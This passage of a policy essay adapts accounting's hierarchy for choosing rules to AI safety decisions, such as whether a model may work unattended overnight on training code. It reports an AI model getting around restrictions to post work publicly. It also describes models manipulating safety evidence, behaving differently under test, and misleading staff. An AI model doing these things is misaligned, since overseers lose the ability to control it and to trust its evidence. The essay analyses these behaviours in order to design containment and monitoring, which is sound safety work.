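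By default, the developer must justify going ahead. A source supports a step only if the developer can use it to argue, with evidence, that the planned safeguards are enough. The absence of a prohibition is not support. OpenAI has moved some way towards this position for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a similar default on a smaller scale. If OpenAI's staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, the company halts the process that triggered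 it.

### The test an answer must meet

A developer could consult every source in the right order and still reach a reckless answer. IAS 8 addresses this problem in accounting by requiring information to be relevant and reliable, whatever sources a company uses. Safety decisions need a similar test, and most of the accounting terms can be adapted for it.

Evidence is relevant if it bears on the harm this model, in this use, could do to anyone. Short tests may reveal little about a model that works alone for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a long-running model that behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing tests had not captured. The developer must also put substance over form. If a model in an "internal trial" holds passwords to working systems, the developer should assess what those passwords let it do.

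Neutrality means weighing evidence the same way regardless of which answer the developer would prefer. One practical check is to write down, before testing, which results would stop the run. Prudence means responding to uncertainty with more protection. The two can conflict, because a developer that exaggerates every risk to be safe can no longer tell which safeguards matter most. A reasonable solution is to be neutral when estimating risk and prudent when choosing safeguards.

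Completeness requires the developer to consider all the unfavourable evidence and every material route to harm, including harm from a series of actions. OpenAI found that each step in a long run can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

The table pairs the main elements of the accounting procedure with their counterparts.

| Accounting element | AI safety counterpart | Does the counterpart exist? |
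|---|---|---|
| A standard that specifically applies | A law or company rule that covers the decision and says what is sufficient | Rarely |
| Standards on similar issues | Binding rules on similar risks | Some, many of them written by AI companies |
| The Conceptual Framework | Agreed objectives, definitions and principles | None |
| Other standard-setters, literature and industry practice | Standards from other industries, research and industry practice | Yes, though general standards are abstract |
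| Relevant and reliable information | Relevant, neutral, prudent and complete reasoning about harm | No adopted test |
| The same policy for similar transactions | The same safeguards for similar models and uses | No general rule |
| A new policy only if it is better, with earlier years restated | A revised framework with reasons, and a review of earlier decisions | Partly: California requires a published justification |
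| Disclosure of significant judgments | Risk reports and transparency reports | Partly, with redactions |
| Disclosure cannot cure a bad policy | Publishing a risk does not make it acceptable | No general rule |
| An independent standard-setter | A body that writes and interprets detailed safety rules | None with the IASB's role |
| Correction of past errors | Rollback and repair | Partly: some harm is permanent |
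| None, because accounts are due every year | The default of not going ahead | Only in some company procedures |

The lack of a conceptual framework probably matters most. Without one, a developer that finds no similar rule has little to consult except its competitors' practices. American companies are in much the same position under ASC 105, but they can first reason from a large body of accounting rules.

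### The overnight model, level by level

In the opening example, a developer wants a model to work unattended overnight on the code that trains and tests the developer's next models. Suppose this is a large Californian developer whose safety framework resembles Anthropic's.

A developer would first look for a standard that covers the decision. Section 22757.12 of California's *Business and Professions Code*, which contains SB 53's framework duty, covers extensive internal use but doesn't specify which safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's more specific policy requires the company's regular risk reports to cover any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic also recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

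Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee that it will. The argument will probably draw on restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the model is unable or disinclined to commit sabotage. The policy does not specify how much of each is enough, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate. A developer with this framework would know what it had to argue and who would approve the argument, but not how much evidence it needed.

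At level 1, a developer can reason from the rules that protect model weights. California requires large developers to describe and follow their practices for securing unreleased weights against unauthorised modification by insiders and outsiders. Training code is similar in that someone who changes it can change the weights it produces, so the developer should start from the controls it already applies to employees who can alter weights. These may include temporary access with the fewest permissions necessary, approval by more than one person, and mandatory code review, all of which appear in a non-binding 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) still publishes.

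The IFRS Interpretations Committee advises considering all applicable aspects of a borrowed standard, and the developer should do the same here rather than choose only the easiest controls. If employees need a second person's approval and have their access logged, the model should too, unless the developer can explain why the model's differences from an employee make a control unnecessary. This analogy supports narrow permissions and human approval before changes take effect. It does not settle whether the model may edit the tests used to evaluate its successors, because rules on weights have little to do with the reliability of evidence.

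The developer therefore takes that issue to level 2. One plausible principle is that a system should not control the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe. Anthropic has raised a related concern that highly capable models might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and manipulate the evidence. Under this principle, the overnight model should not be able to change safety tests, monitoring code or its own logs, though it could still suggest changes for an engineer to make. No agreed framework contains this principle, so the developer has to defend it as well as its application.

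Level 3 helps with the practical details. OpenAI paused its long-running model, then added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. The company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. This is useful evidence for such a monitor, but the sample was small and included only failures OpenAI already knew about.

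OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. An instruction given in the evening may have little effect by three in the morning, so the developer should enforce important limits through permissions. If the monitor pauses a session while the user is asleep, the prudent choice is to leave it paused until someone has looked at it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate headings for containment during research and for alignment testing and close monitoring during internal deployment. The overnight model is a research tool that does real work inside the company, so it arguably needs both sets of safeguards. If a competitor let its model edit safety tests, that would not justify the developer doing the same, because the practice conflicts with the principle from level 2.

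None of these sources supports giving the model open internet access, so the default applies to that part of the plan. The developer can let the model work on an isolated copy of the code, with no internet connection and no passwords to other systems. Engineers read each change before they add it to the real code, and for the first month the model works only on unimportant projects. Another developer might reasonably allow a short list of approved websites if it had good evidence that its isolation software worked. The procedure allows either approach but rules out the original plan of giving the model broad access and checking the results later.

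### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike an accounting policy, which describes events, a safety decision causes them. If a bank wrongly leaves borrowed gold off its balance sheet, the error misleads readers but does not affect the gold itself. Accounting influences events only indirectly, for example through the capital that regulators make banks hold. Disclosure also protects investors much more than it protects people whom a dangerous model might harm. Investors who dislike a candid note in the accounts can sell their shares, but people exposed to a dangerous model usually cannot opt out.

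Disclosure can also create risks. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* considers proposals to copy FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, and notes that what FINRA's examiners learn about a broker has never itself been sensitive for national security. By contrast, a detailed explanation of why a model's monitor is adequate could help someone defeat the monitor.

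A company has to issue its accounts on time even when no standard fits, but an AI developer can usually wait. The AI hierarchy can therefore make waiting the default, which IAS 8 does not. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring.

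Waiting has drawbacks, however, and Anthropic has changed its policy partly because of them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it commits to delay its own until it can make a strong safety argument, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The argument about competitors has some force against a long pause in all development, but it is much weaker against restricting a single use of a model. A company is unlikely to fall behind its competitors because it keeps engineers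 in charge of its safety tests overnight.

Some safety decisions cannot wait. If a model has already entered someone else's computer system, doing nothing may let the harm grow. In such cases the default should be to limit the harm, for example by stopping the model and telling the system's owner.

The treatment of mistakes also differs. The IASB defines restatement as correcting past figures as if the error had never occurred. This is sometimes impracticable because a company cannot work out the error's effects on earlier years, even after every reasonable effort. With AI, a developer may easily identify the effects but be unable to undo them. During one internal test, OpenAI's long-running model got around restrictions and posted its work to a public code repository. The company quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. This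 did little harm because the work concerned a public contest in training small models, but releasing a weapon design would do more.

For the overnight model, engineers can restore yesterday's code in minutes. They would also have to retrain any model that a flawed version of the code had trained and repeat any safety test it had affected. They can do this only if they know which version each model and test used, so the developer should check that its records show this before calling the run reversible.

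Finally, the bodies that write accounting standards are largely independent of the companies that apply them, whereas AI companies write many of their own rules. Anthropic issued the ninth version of its policy in July 2026, the fifth that year, although some changes were minor. Legislation does not completely solve this problem. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the American state proposals that became law were the more modest ones, which mirror industry practice. A developer that reasons from such a law may therefore be relying on a choice its own industry made earlier.

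The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) concludes that government must have the final authority over safety standards. Anthropic also thinks the best arrangement would probably involve third parties deciding which safety arguments are adequate. Rules that originate in industry practice can still be good. O'Reilly recounts that American accountants began by standardising methods that businesses had developed over centuries. A separate body now decides which of those methods are acceptable, but frontier AI has no such body.

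The AI hierarchy therefore needs a restriction that IAS 8 does not. A developer must not rewrite its framework to permit a particular step and then cite the new text as the applicable standard for that step. It has to treat the rewrite as the decision and justify it through the levels of the hierarchy.

### Should principles come before analogies?

Developers dealing with a new risk have good reason to put principles first, because existing rules were written for the dangers their writers knew. Controls on employees are designed for a person who gets tired, does one thing at a time and fears dismissal, but a model may make hundreds of changes in a night, and several copies can work at once. A developer that begins with the employee rules may put all its effort into adapting them and never ask what else could go wrong. Cryptocurrency holders faced a related problem when they had to apply an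 accounting standard that the IASB designed for assets such as patents and customer lists.

On the other hand, principles are easier to interpret in a company's favor. A company that requires two people to approve changes to its weights will find it hard to explain why a model needs no approval to change the training code. But it could reconcile almost any plan with a principle such as keeping risk low. AI safety has no agreed conceptual framework, so putting principles first would in practice mean that each company relied on its own principles.

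The accounting order also does not force anyone to use a poor analogy, because a developer can turn to principles for any part of a decision that no similar rule fits, as the Interpretations Committee did with the tax deposit. Every answer must also pass the test of completeness, so an analogy that leaves a serious route to harm uncovered is not enough, however well it fits otherwise. With these two protections, it seems better to keep similar rules first.

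Another objection is that international risk standards should rank above companies' own frameworks, because recognised bodies approve them by consensus and other industries have tested them for decades. But general risk standards are too abstract to determine whether the overnight model's monitor catches enough, so they are more useful as a method of analysis than as a higher authority on what is sufficient. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards' rigour with the frameworks' more specific content. For instance, a developer would justify its thresholds and decide in advance whether a bad assessment leads to stronger safeguards, a halt in development or a decision not to release. This would improve the developer's reasoning at every level.

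## When can a rule written for another risk be applied by analogy?

At level 1 of the hierarchy, a developer reasons from binding rules on similar risks, so its judgment depends heavily on which risks it counts as similar. Banks that lent gold disagreed about this. An AI developer has even more room to choose a convenient comparison, because a model that writes code resembles an employee in some ways and software in others.

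A rule written for one risk can be applied to another by analogy when the two are similar in the respects that justify the rule. A rule against naked flames in a petrol store extends to a flour mill, because flour dust in the air can also explode. It does not extend to a water tank that looks exactly like a petrol tank, because water does not burn.

### A test for analogies

No AI company or regulator has adopted the test below. It combines precautions that accountants, aviation officials and safety inspectors already take when they apply a rule by analogy.

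1. State what harm the source rule prevents and how it prevents it.
2. List the features of the original setting that the rule needs in order to work.
3. Check each feature in the new case, and treat a feature as absent if nobody knows.
4. Take over every part of the rule that bears on the issue, including the costly parts.
5. Record each difference and what compensates for it.
6. Find the strongest rival analogy and explain why it is worse.

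Step 4 follows the IFRS Interpretations Committee's 2011 decision against applying only the convenient part of a standard. An American rule on aircraft fuel tanks shows what compensation means in step 5. Under eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (2026), officials may accept a design that does not meet some provisions if other factors "provide an equivalent level of safety". If nothing compensates for a missing feature, the developer should drop the analogy for that issue and turn to principles.

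### How American aviation handles an unforeseen design

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of airliner against standing safety rules. When those rules lack adequate standards for a "novel or unusual design feature", the FAA prescribes extra requirements for that aircraft, called special conditions, under section 21.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

Boeing applied to certify its 787 in 2003 and planned to use large rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The FAA's battery rules dated from 1965, with additions in the late 1970s after nickel-cadmium batteries caught fire. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) explained that these rules were no longer enough because lithium-ion batteries were more prone to thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure, especially when overcharged. Draining some types too far could also permanently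 reduce their capacity, and the crew's usual voltage check would not detect the loss. Some contained a flammable liquid.

The FAA kept the parts of its battery rules that still applied. It also extended its fire-protection rule for flammable fluids to the new batteries. It had never applied that rule to airliner batteries before, because the liquids in older ones did not burn. This analogy passes the test because the rule exists to stop leaking liquid from feeding a fire, and the new batteries could leak flammable liquid. The FAA then wrote new requirements on overcharging, over-discharging and the storage of spare batteries.

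When the FAA published its proposal in April 2007, the Air Line Pilots Association asked it to require a way for the crew to put out a battery fire. The FAA replied that its conditions were meant to prevent such fires and made no changes. The nine final requirements took effect that November, the second of which required a design that ruled out thermal runaway.

In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery failed. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US accident investigators' report on the Boston fire, shows that the companies had also borrowed evidence and had done it poorly.

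The battery maker, GS Yuasa, had no service history for the new cells, so it estimated their failure rate from about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. Boeing concluded that a cell would vent, or release its contents under pressure, about once in 10 million flight hours. Both incidents happened within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. At Boeing's estimated rate, the chance of even one such event in that time would have been roughly one in 200. NTSB investigators found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell were used, although only the aircraft cells would go through changes in altitude.

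Boeing also set the battery's maximum operating temperature at 70°C, the same limit as for nickel-cadmium batteries on other aircraft. In later tests, the new cells began to heat themselves at 62°C. To show that a failure would not spread from one cell to the next, Boeing relied on a single test in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell. The battery was a preproduction version, tested below its maximum temperature and without the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft.

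The FAA's reviewers missed these weaknesses, as did the Boeing employees who made some findings on the FAA's behalf. According to the investigators, this was partly because no document linked each special condition to the assumptions and tests meant to satisfy it. The investigators also thought that Boeing should have allowed for a failure spreading between cells, because so much depended on a poorly supported assumption. Boeing's redesign put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside, which protects the aircraft even if the next estimate of the failure rate is also wrong.

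The FAA's choice of which rules to borrow was mostly sound, and a joint review with Boeing later found the 787 soundly designed overall. The numbers were the weak part, so a developer that borrows a rule should separately justify any numbers that come with it.

### Good practice and gross disproportion in Britain

British law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, treats this as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that in most cases inspectors compare an employer's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. An employer that takes a different approach must satisfy HSE that it is at least as effective.

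When a new technology has no relevant good practice, the employer follows existing practice as far as it applies and looks for further ways to reduce the risk. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, when HSE considers how to control a hazard, it also looks at good practice from comparable circumstances in other fields if that practice is directly transferable or can be suitably modified.

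HSE presumes that employers will adopt any further safety measures they find. Under a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an employer can refuse a measure only by showing that the money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if its costs exceed its benefits in a normal cost-benefit analysis.

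UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views held by a pipeline operators' association, gives an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. It has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The draft values the prevention of a death at £1.25 million, a serious injury at £140,000 and a slight injury at £11,000. The benefit of removing the risk entirely is:

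(20 × £1,250,000 + 40 × £140,000 + 200 × £11,000) × 1/100,000 × 25 = £8,200

Because the explosion would be so severe, the draft allows costs of up to about ten times the benefit, or £82,000. The company would probably have to adopt a £50,000 measure that removed the risk, even at six times the benefit, but could probably refuse one that cost £500,000.

HSE has no fixed formula for what counts as gross disproportion. According to its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high risks to the public. An employer cannot rely on such a calculation alone or use it to undermine good practice.

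The result also depends heavily on the estimated frequency. If the explosion were a hundred times more likely, the benefit would be £820,000 and the company might have to spend up to £8.2 million.

In both countries, the company and a regulator must accept the judgment. The FAA writes the special conditions and decides whether an aircraft meets them, and HSE decides what counts as good practice. A frontier developer that reasons by analogy is usually the only judge of its argument, so it has more reason to write down the steps for others to check.

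### From biological misuse to attacks on waterworks

Suppose a developer's safety framework has a detailed rule for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Before release, experts must test how much the model helps. The developer must then block dangerous requests, monitor accounts for repeated attempts, make exceptions only for vetted researchers and protect the model's weights from theft. Testers find that a new model could help a novice sabotage the control equipment at a waterworks, but no law or company rule specifies what precautions would be sufficient.

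The biological rule exists because lack of expertise stops most people who might want to cause mass harm, and a capable model could supply that expertise. The rule works best under five conditions:

- Expertise is one of the main obstacles to an attack.
- A single success could harm many people.
- Few legitimate users need the dangerous details.
- An attack takes long enough for monitoring to catch it.
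- The model only gives advice, and a person has to act on it.

The first two conditions hold for the waterworks, and the developer can check the first by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. The third is weaker, because engineers ask about this equipment every day. Nobody knows whether the fourth holds, so the developer should assume it doesn't. The last fails if the model can operate a computer, because the model might then carry out the intrusion itself.

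The developer should therefore adopt the whole rule and add to it. Vetting will take more work than it did for biology, since more customers have a good reason to ask, but it should still be included. The developer could give verified plant operators and their suppliers separate access. To make up for the doubt about monitoring, it could check sensitive requests before the model answers. It also needs to block both answers and actions that target control systems without the owner's permission.

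The developer should also check that the biological rule still works for biology. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that a model that can read long documents may help with biological weapons by using material it finds or receives during use, even if it never learned that material in training. A rule that relied on leaving dangerous papers out of the training data would not prevent this. The waterworks rule would have the same problem, because a user could upload the equipment manual.

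The strongest competing analogy is probably to the developer's rule for ordinary software flaws, which looks closer because both risks involve computers. Suppose that rule lets the model explain most flaws, on the grounds that defenders can fix a flaw quickly once they understand it. That reason does not hold for a waterworks, which may run the same equipment for many years and be unable to shut it down for an update. The developer should therefore reject the analogy, except perhaps for flaws that operators have already fixed.

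### From laboratory containment to a model under training

Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens keep them in sealed rooms, with air pressure low enough that any leak flows inward. They filter the air that leaves, sterilise waste and restrict who may enter. Where the law requires these measures, a developer can treat the requirements as a level 1 source.

The purpose carries over well. Containment exists because one leak could harm people who never agreed to the risk, and nobody might be able to undo it. The same could be true of a dangerous model that copied itself to outside computers. The features that make containment work carry over less well:

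| What containment relies on | A pathogen | A model under training | Possible compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff know the hazard before they start | They classify the organism first | Its abilities may grow during training | Contain it for the highest level it might plausibly reach, and pause to retest |
| The contained thing does not look for a way out | It cannot plan | It may look for flaws, or use one to finish a task | Have people and other models try to break out with the same tools |
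| Tests predict later behaviour | It does not react to being tested | It may behave differently if it detects a test | Test the barrier itself, and don't treat good behaviour as proof |
| Staff can make whatever leaves harmless | They sterilise the waste | The developer wants to use its code and text | Inspect outputs and limit which kinds may leave |
| The contained thing cannot influence staff | It cannot communicate | It may persuade or mislead them | Require two people to open any connection |

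Training can make the second problem worse. In reinforcement learning, a model that gets around a restriction may finish its task and earn a reward, which makes it more likely to do so again. A laboratory would do something similar if it bred its next generation of bacteria from those that got through the filter. The developer can withhold the reward whenever it detects an evasion, but this may favour evasions that its monitors miss.

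The preference for simple physical barriers still applies to AI training. HSE's principles for nuclear plants rank passive protection, which is always in place, above active devices that respond to a fault. A training network with no connection to the outside is passive, whereas a monitor that cuts the connection works only if it detects the problem in time.

The developer must also accept the burdensome parts of laboratory practice. If a barrier fails, work stops until someone has repaired and tested it. Anything that leaves the laboratory is treated as contaminated until staff have made it safe. A developer that seals its training network but lets researchers copy model-written code straight into other company systems has left out the second rule.

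The main alternative to the laboratory analogy is employee controls, which the developer in the overnight example started from. Employees can plan, deceive and respond to surveillance, so this analogy is strong where the laboratory one is weak. But employee controls rely on most staff being honest, and they let people in to do their jobs. The developer can use each analogy where it fits better, taking the barrier from laboratory practice and monitoring and approvals from employee controls.

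No compensation in the table would cover a model that is better at finding flaws than anyone who tests its containment. The analogy would support stronger isolation but could not show that the isolation was enough, so the developer would follow the default and not go ahead.

### What survives without failure data

Critics can object that these analogies draw on fields with long records of failure. The FAA wrote its nickel-cadmium rules after a series of battery fires, and HSE's example depends on knowing how often a plant explodes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI because the technology changes so quickly. It adds that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

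HSE warns that too small a sample of accident records can mislead, and that too broad a sample may include accidents that developed differently. AI developers face both problems, because they have few records for their newest model and the records for older models may describe different behaviour. Boeing's estimate was badly wrong even for a battery, which is simpler than an AI model.

The objection is strong against borrowed numbers, because a developer cannot assume that a failure rate, temperature limit or inspection interval from another field will hold for a model. Campos and colleagues are more hopeful about producing new numbers. They suggest, for example, asking experts which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company. Such estimates can show where experts disagree and which safeguards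 matter most. But they are still judgments, so a developer should not relax a safeguard because of them alone.

The reasons behind a rule carry over to a new risk much better, as do its list of ways things can go wrong and any safeguard that works regardless of how often failures occur. For hazards that could harm many people at once, HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) gives sound engineering more weight than arguments about the probability of failure. HSE also accepts similarity to a known serious danger as a reason for precaution when the science is too uncertain for a normal risk assessment.

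Comparison can help even without a numerical estimate. In 1993 HSE studied crowd safety at Pinner Fair, an annual London event that draws about 50,000 people. Its staff watched the fair, compared it with codes of practice and similar events, and ranked the risks from very low to very high. A follow-up the next year found significant improvements. Crowds are much better understood than frontier models, so this example only modestly supports using analogies in AI.

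Without failure data, an analogy is a better reason to add a safeguard than to remove one. Isolating a harmless model wastes a developer's time and money, but dropping a safeguard because similar systems have never failed repeats the mistake made with the industrial battery cells. A developer should have evidence from its own model before it relaxes a borrowed safeguard.

This could lead a developer to adopt precautions from every field that looks vaguely similar. The first three steps of the test limit that by requiring a safeguard to serve the same purpose and work in the new setting. HSE also says employers need not take every possible precaution. It says spending £1 million is obviously disproportionate to spare five workers bruised knees, but obviously proportionate to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

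A developer can make comparisons as clear as these without failure data. In less obvious cases, it cannot estimate a safeguard's benefit, so it will struggle to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to that benefit. The British test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave the safeguard out, so a developer that followed it would usually have to adopt the safeguard.

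## What principles should decide when no similar rule exists?

The IASB's Conceptual Framework could settle the tax deposit question because it already defined an asset. An AI developer that reaches level 2 of the hierarchy has no such text to consult. Such a text would have to settle whose interests count, which harms are severe, how much risk is acceptable, who bears the burden of proof, how to treat uncertainty, and how far benefits can offset risk. Companies and researchers have made proposals on all of these, but they agree more on the form of the answers than on their content.

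### Whose interests and which harms

Even the general risk standards differ on whose interests matter. According to Ziosi and colleagues' *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under ISO 31000, a developer could list the loss of its commercial lead as a risk alongside injury to strangers. The paper gives priority to Guide 51, which seems right for decisions whose worst effects fall outside the company. The overnight model's benefits would go mostly to its developer, while a flaw it introduced into later models could hurt anyone who used them.

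People outside the company should also have a say in the limits. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should decide, through democratically legitimate processes, how much AI risk is tolerable. Until they do, developers should set a limit themselves, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

Definitions of severe harm also differ. California defines catastrophic risk by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage, while Anthropic relies on plain meaning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' policies, criticises one developer for ruling out some risks of "severe harm" without defining the term. A numerical definition is easy to apply but can miss slow or scattered damage, while a broad description lets the company decide what it covers. A sensible framework would use numbers,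 add up harm across connected incidents, and include a separate category for irreversible harm.

A developer would also need a rule for dangers that nobody understands well. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the risk well enough. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that a developer could justify the omission by showing that the chance of catastrophe from persuasion is below some stated percentage, but not by saying that it doesn't understand the risk. Their objection is sound, and a developer should include such dangers on its list and mark them as poorly understood.

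### How much risk is acceptable

Some industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Campos and colleagues report that the FAA allows airliners less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

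AI companies say they keep risk acceptable, but do not give a figure for what is acceptable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes such policies as ways to keep risk at an "acceptable level". The companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. A threshold specifies when a developer should add safeguards, but not how much danger may remain afterwards. In February 2025, Campos and colleagues found no developer that had explicitly set a risk tolerance, meaning a level of risk it commits not to exceed. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 4 per cent for this part of its policy, partly because the company had no criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

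Campos and colleagues propose eventually expressing risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. This lets a developer compare different risks, but a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person then counts the same as a 1 in a billion chance of killing 100 million, since both come to 0.1 expected deaths. Anyone who thinks the larger disaster deserves extra caution needs a separate limit for it.

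In the meantime, they suggest setting a maximum probability for a specific event, for example at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They use this figure to illustrate the format, and as an actual limit it would be very permissive. At a constant 10 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is 65 per cent. If five companies each took the full 10 per cent as their own allowance, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one event in a single year would be 41 per cent. The limit therefore has to cover the whole industry, and somebody has to divide it among the companies.

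A tolerance becomes useful when the developer links it to measurable quantities. Campos and colleagues pair each measure of danger with a required level of protection. Suppose a developer just meets its tolerance with a filter that lets through 1 per cent of requests for help with an attack. If the next model makes each successful request twice as likely to lead to harm, the filter may let through only 0.5 per cent. If the developer can't achieve that, it must pause development until it can.

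Many developers instead consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to some baseline, such as what people could do without it. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies choose different baselines. If a baseline includes other companies' models, it can rise every year, so that each new model adds little while total risk keeps growing.

### The burden of proof and the safety case

Capability thresholds put part of the burden of proof on whoever suspects danger, because stronger safeguards apply only once there is some sign that a model has reached the threshold. A safety case puts the burden on the developer. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries used safety cases before the debate about them reached frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides them into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the overnight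 model, a small part of a safety case might look like this:

- **Claim (the objective):** for the next three months, no change by the model will reach the company's safety tests without an engineer's approval.
- **Scope:** one model, working on an isolated copy of the code, with no internet access.
- **Argument:** the model has no permission to write to the tests, and an engineer reads each change before adding it to the real code.
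- **Evidence:** records of the model's permissions, the results of attempts to get round them, and an exercise in which engineers looked for flaws that colleagues had planted.

The developer then has to look for evidence that would defeat the argument. Someone may find that the copied code contains a forgotten password that gives write access to the tests. Or the engineers may miss 3 of 20 planted flaws, which would make their approval weaker evidence than the claim implies. The developer should also ask whether one event could disable several protections at once. Three independent protections that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand. If the same stolen password disables all three, the chance is closer to one in ten.

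Setting the scope is harder for a model that anyone can use for anything. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers first decide which parts of the world belong to the system, then argue that the system is safe under specified conditions and usually for its intended use. Long doubts that engineers yet know how to apply these methods to advanced AI. It is easier to argue that the overnight model is safe than to argue the same for a public release, because the developer controls nearly all of the overnight model's conditions. This is another reason to begin with a restricted use.

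OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is the most relevant industry statement. It covers technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. 卜 summarises the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation must address how the company trains a model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, identifying weaknesses in the argument and independently assessing the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

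The veto shifts the burden of proof to the training team, which has to persuade every reviewer because any one of them can block the run. But all the reviewers work for a company that wants the run to succeed. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* warns that asking people to argue for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. A dissent report reduces that danger if its author has enough time, enough access and no reason to fear the consequences.

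OpenAI admits that it has not reached the ideal, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star." It says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that the ideal is achievable. The paper criticizes a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, or halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors would probably accept weak cases, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. The scheme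 would also fail to address the danger that someone steals a model, or the methods for making it, before deployment. As a stopgap, Westover would prefer simple legal limits, such as a six-month wait before companies may use new models for AI research.

This is a serious objection to using safety cases to regulate the pace of the whole industry. It is weaker against a narrow claim about permissions and code review, because an outsider can check that claim without knowing the model's goals. Developers should keep their claims narrow and, when they can't make the safety case, record that it failed.

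### What clean tests can prove

Much of the evidence in a safety case consists of tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the overnight model has some fixed chance *p* of misbehaving in a session, and sessions are independent. The chance of seeing *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

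If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. The table applies this to a developer that plans to run 200 sessions a night, or 73,000 a year.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate the trials leave open | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10 per cent | 7,300 |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 730 |
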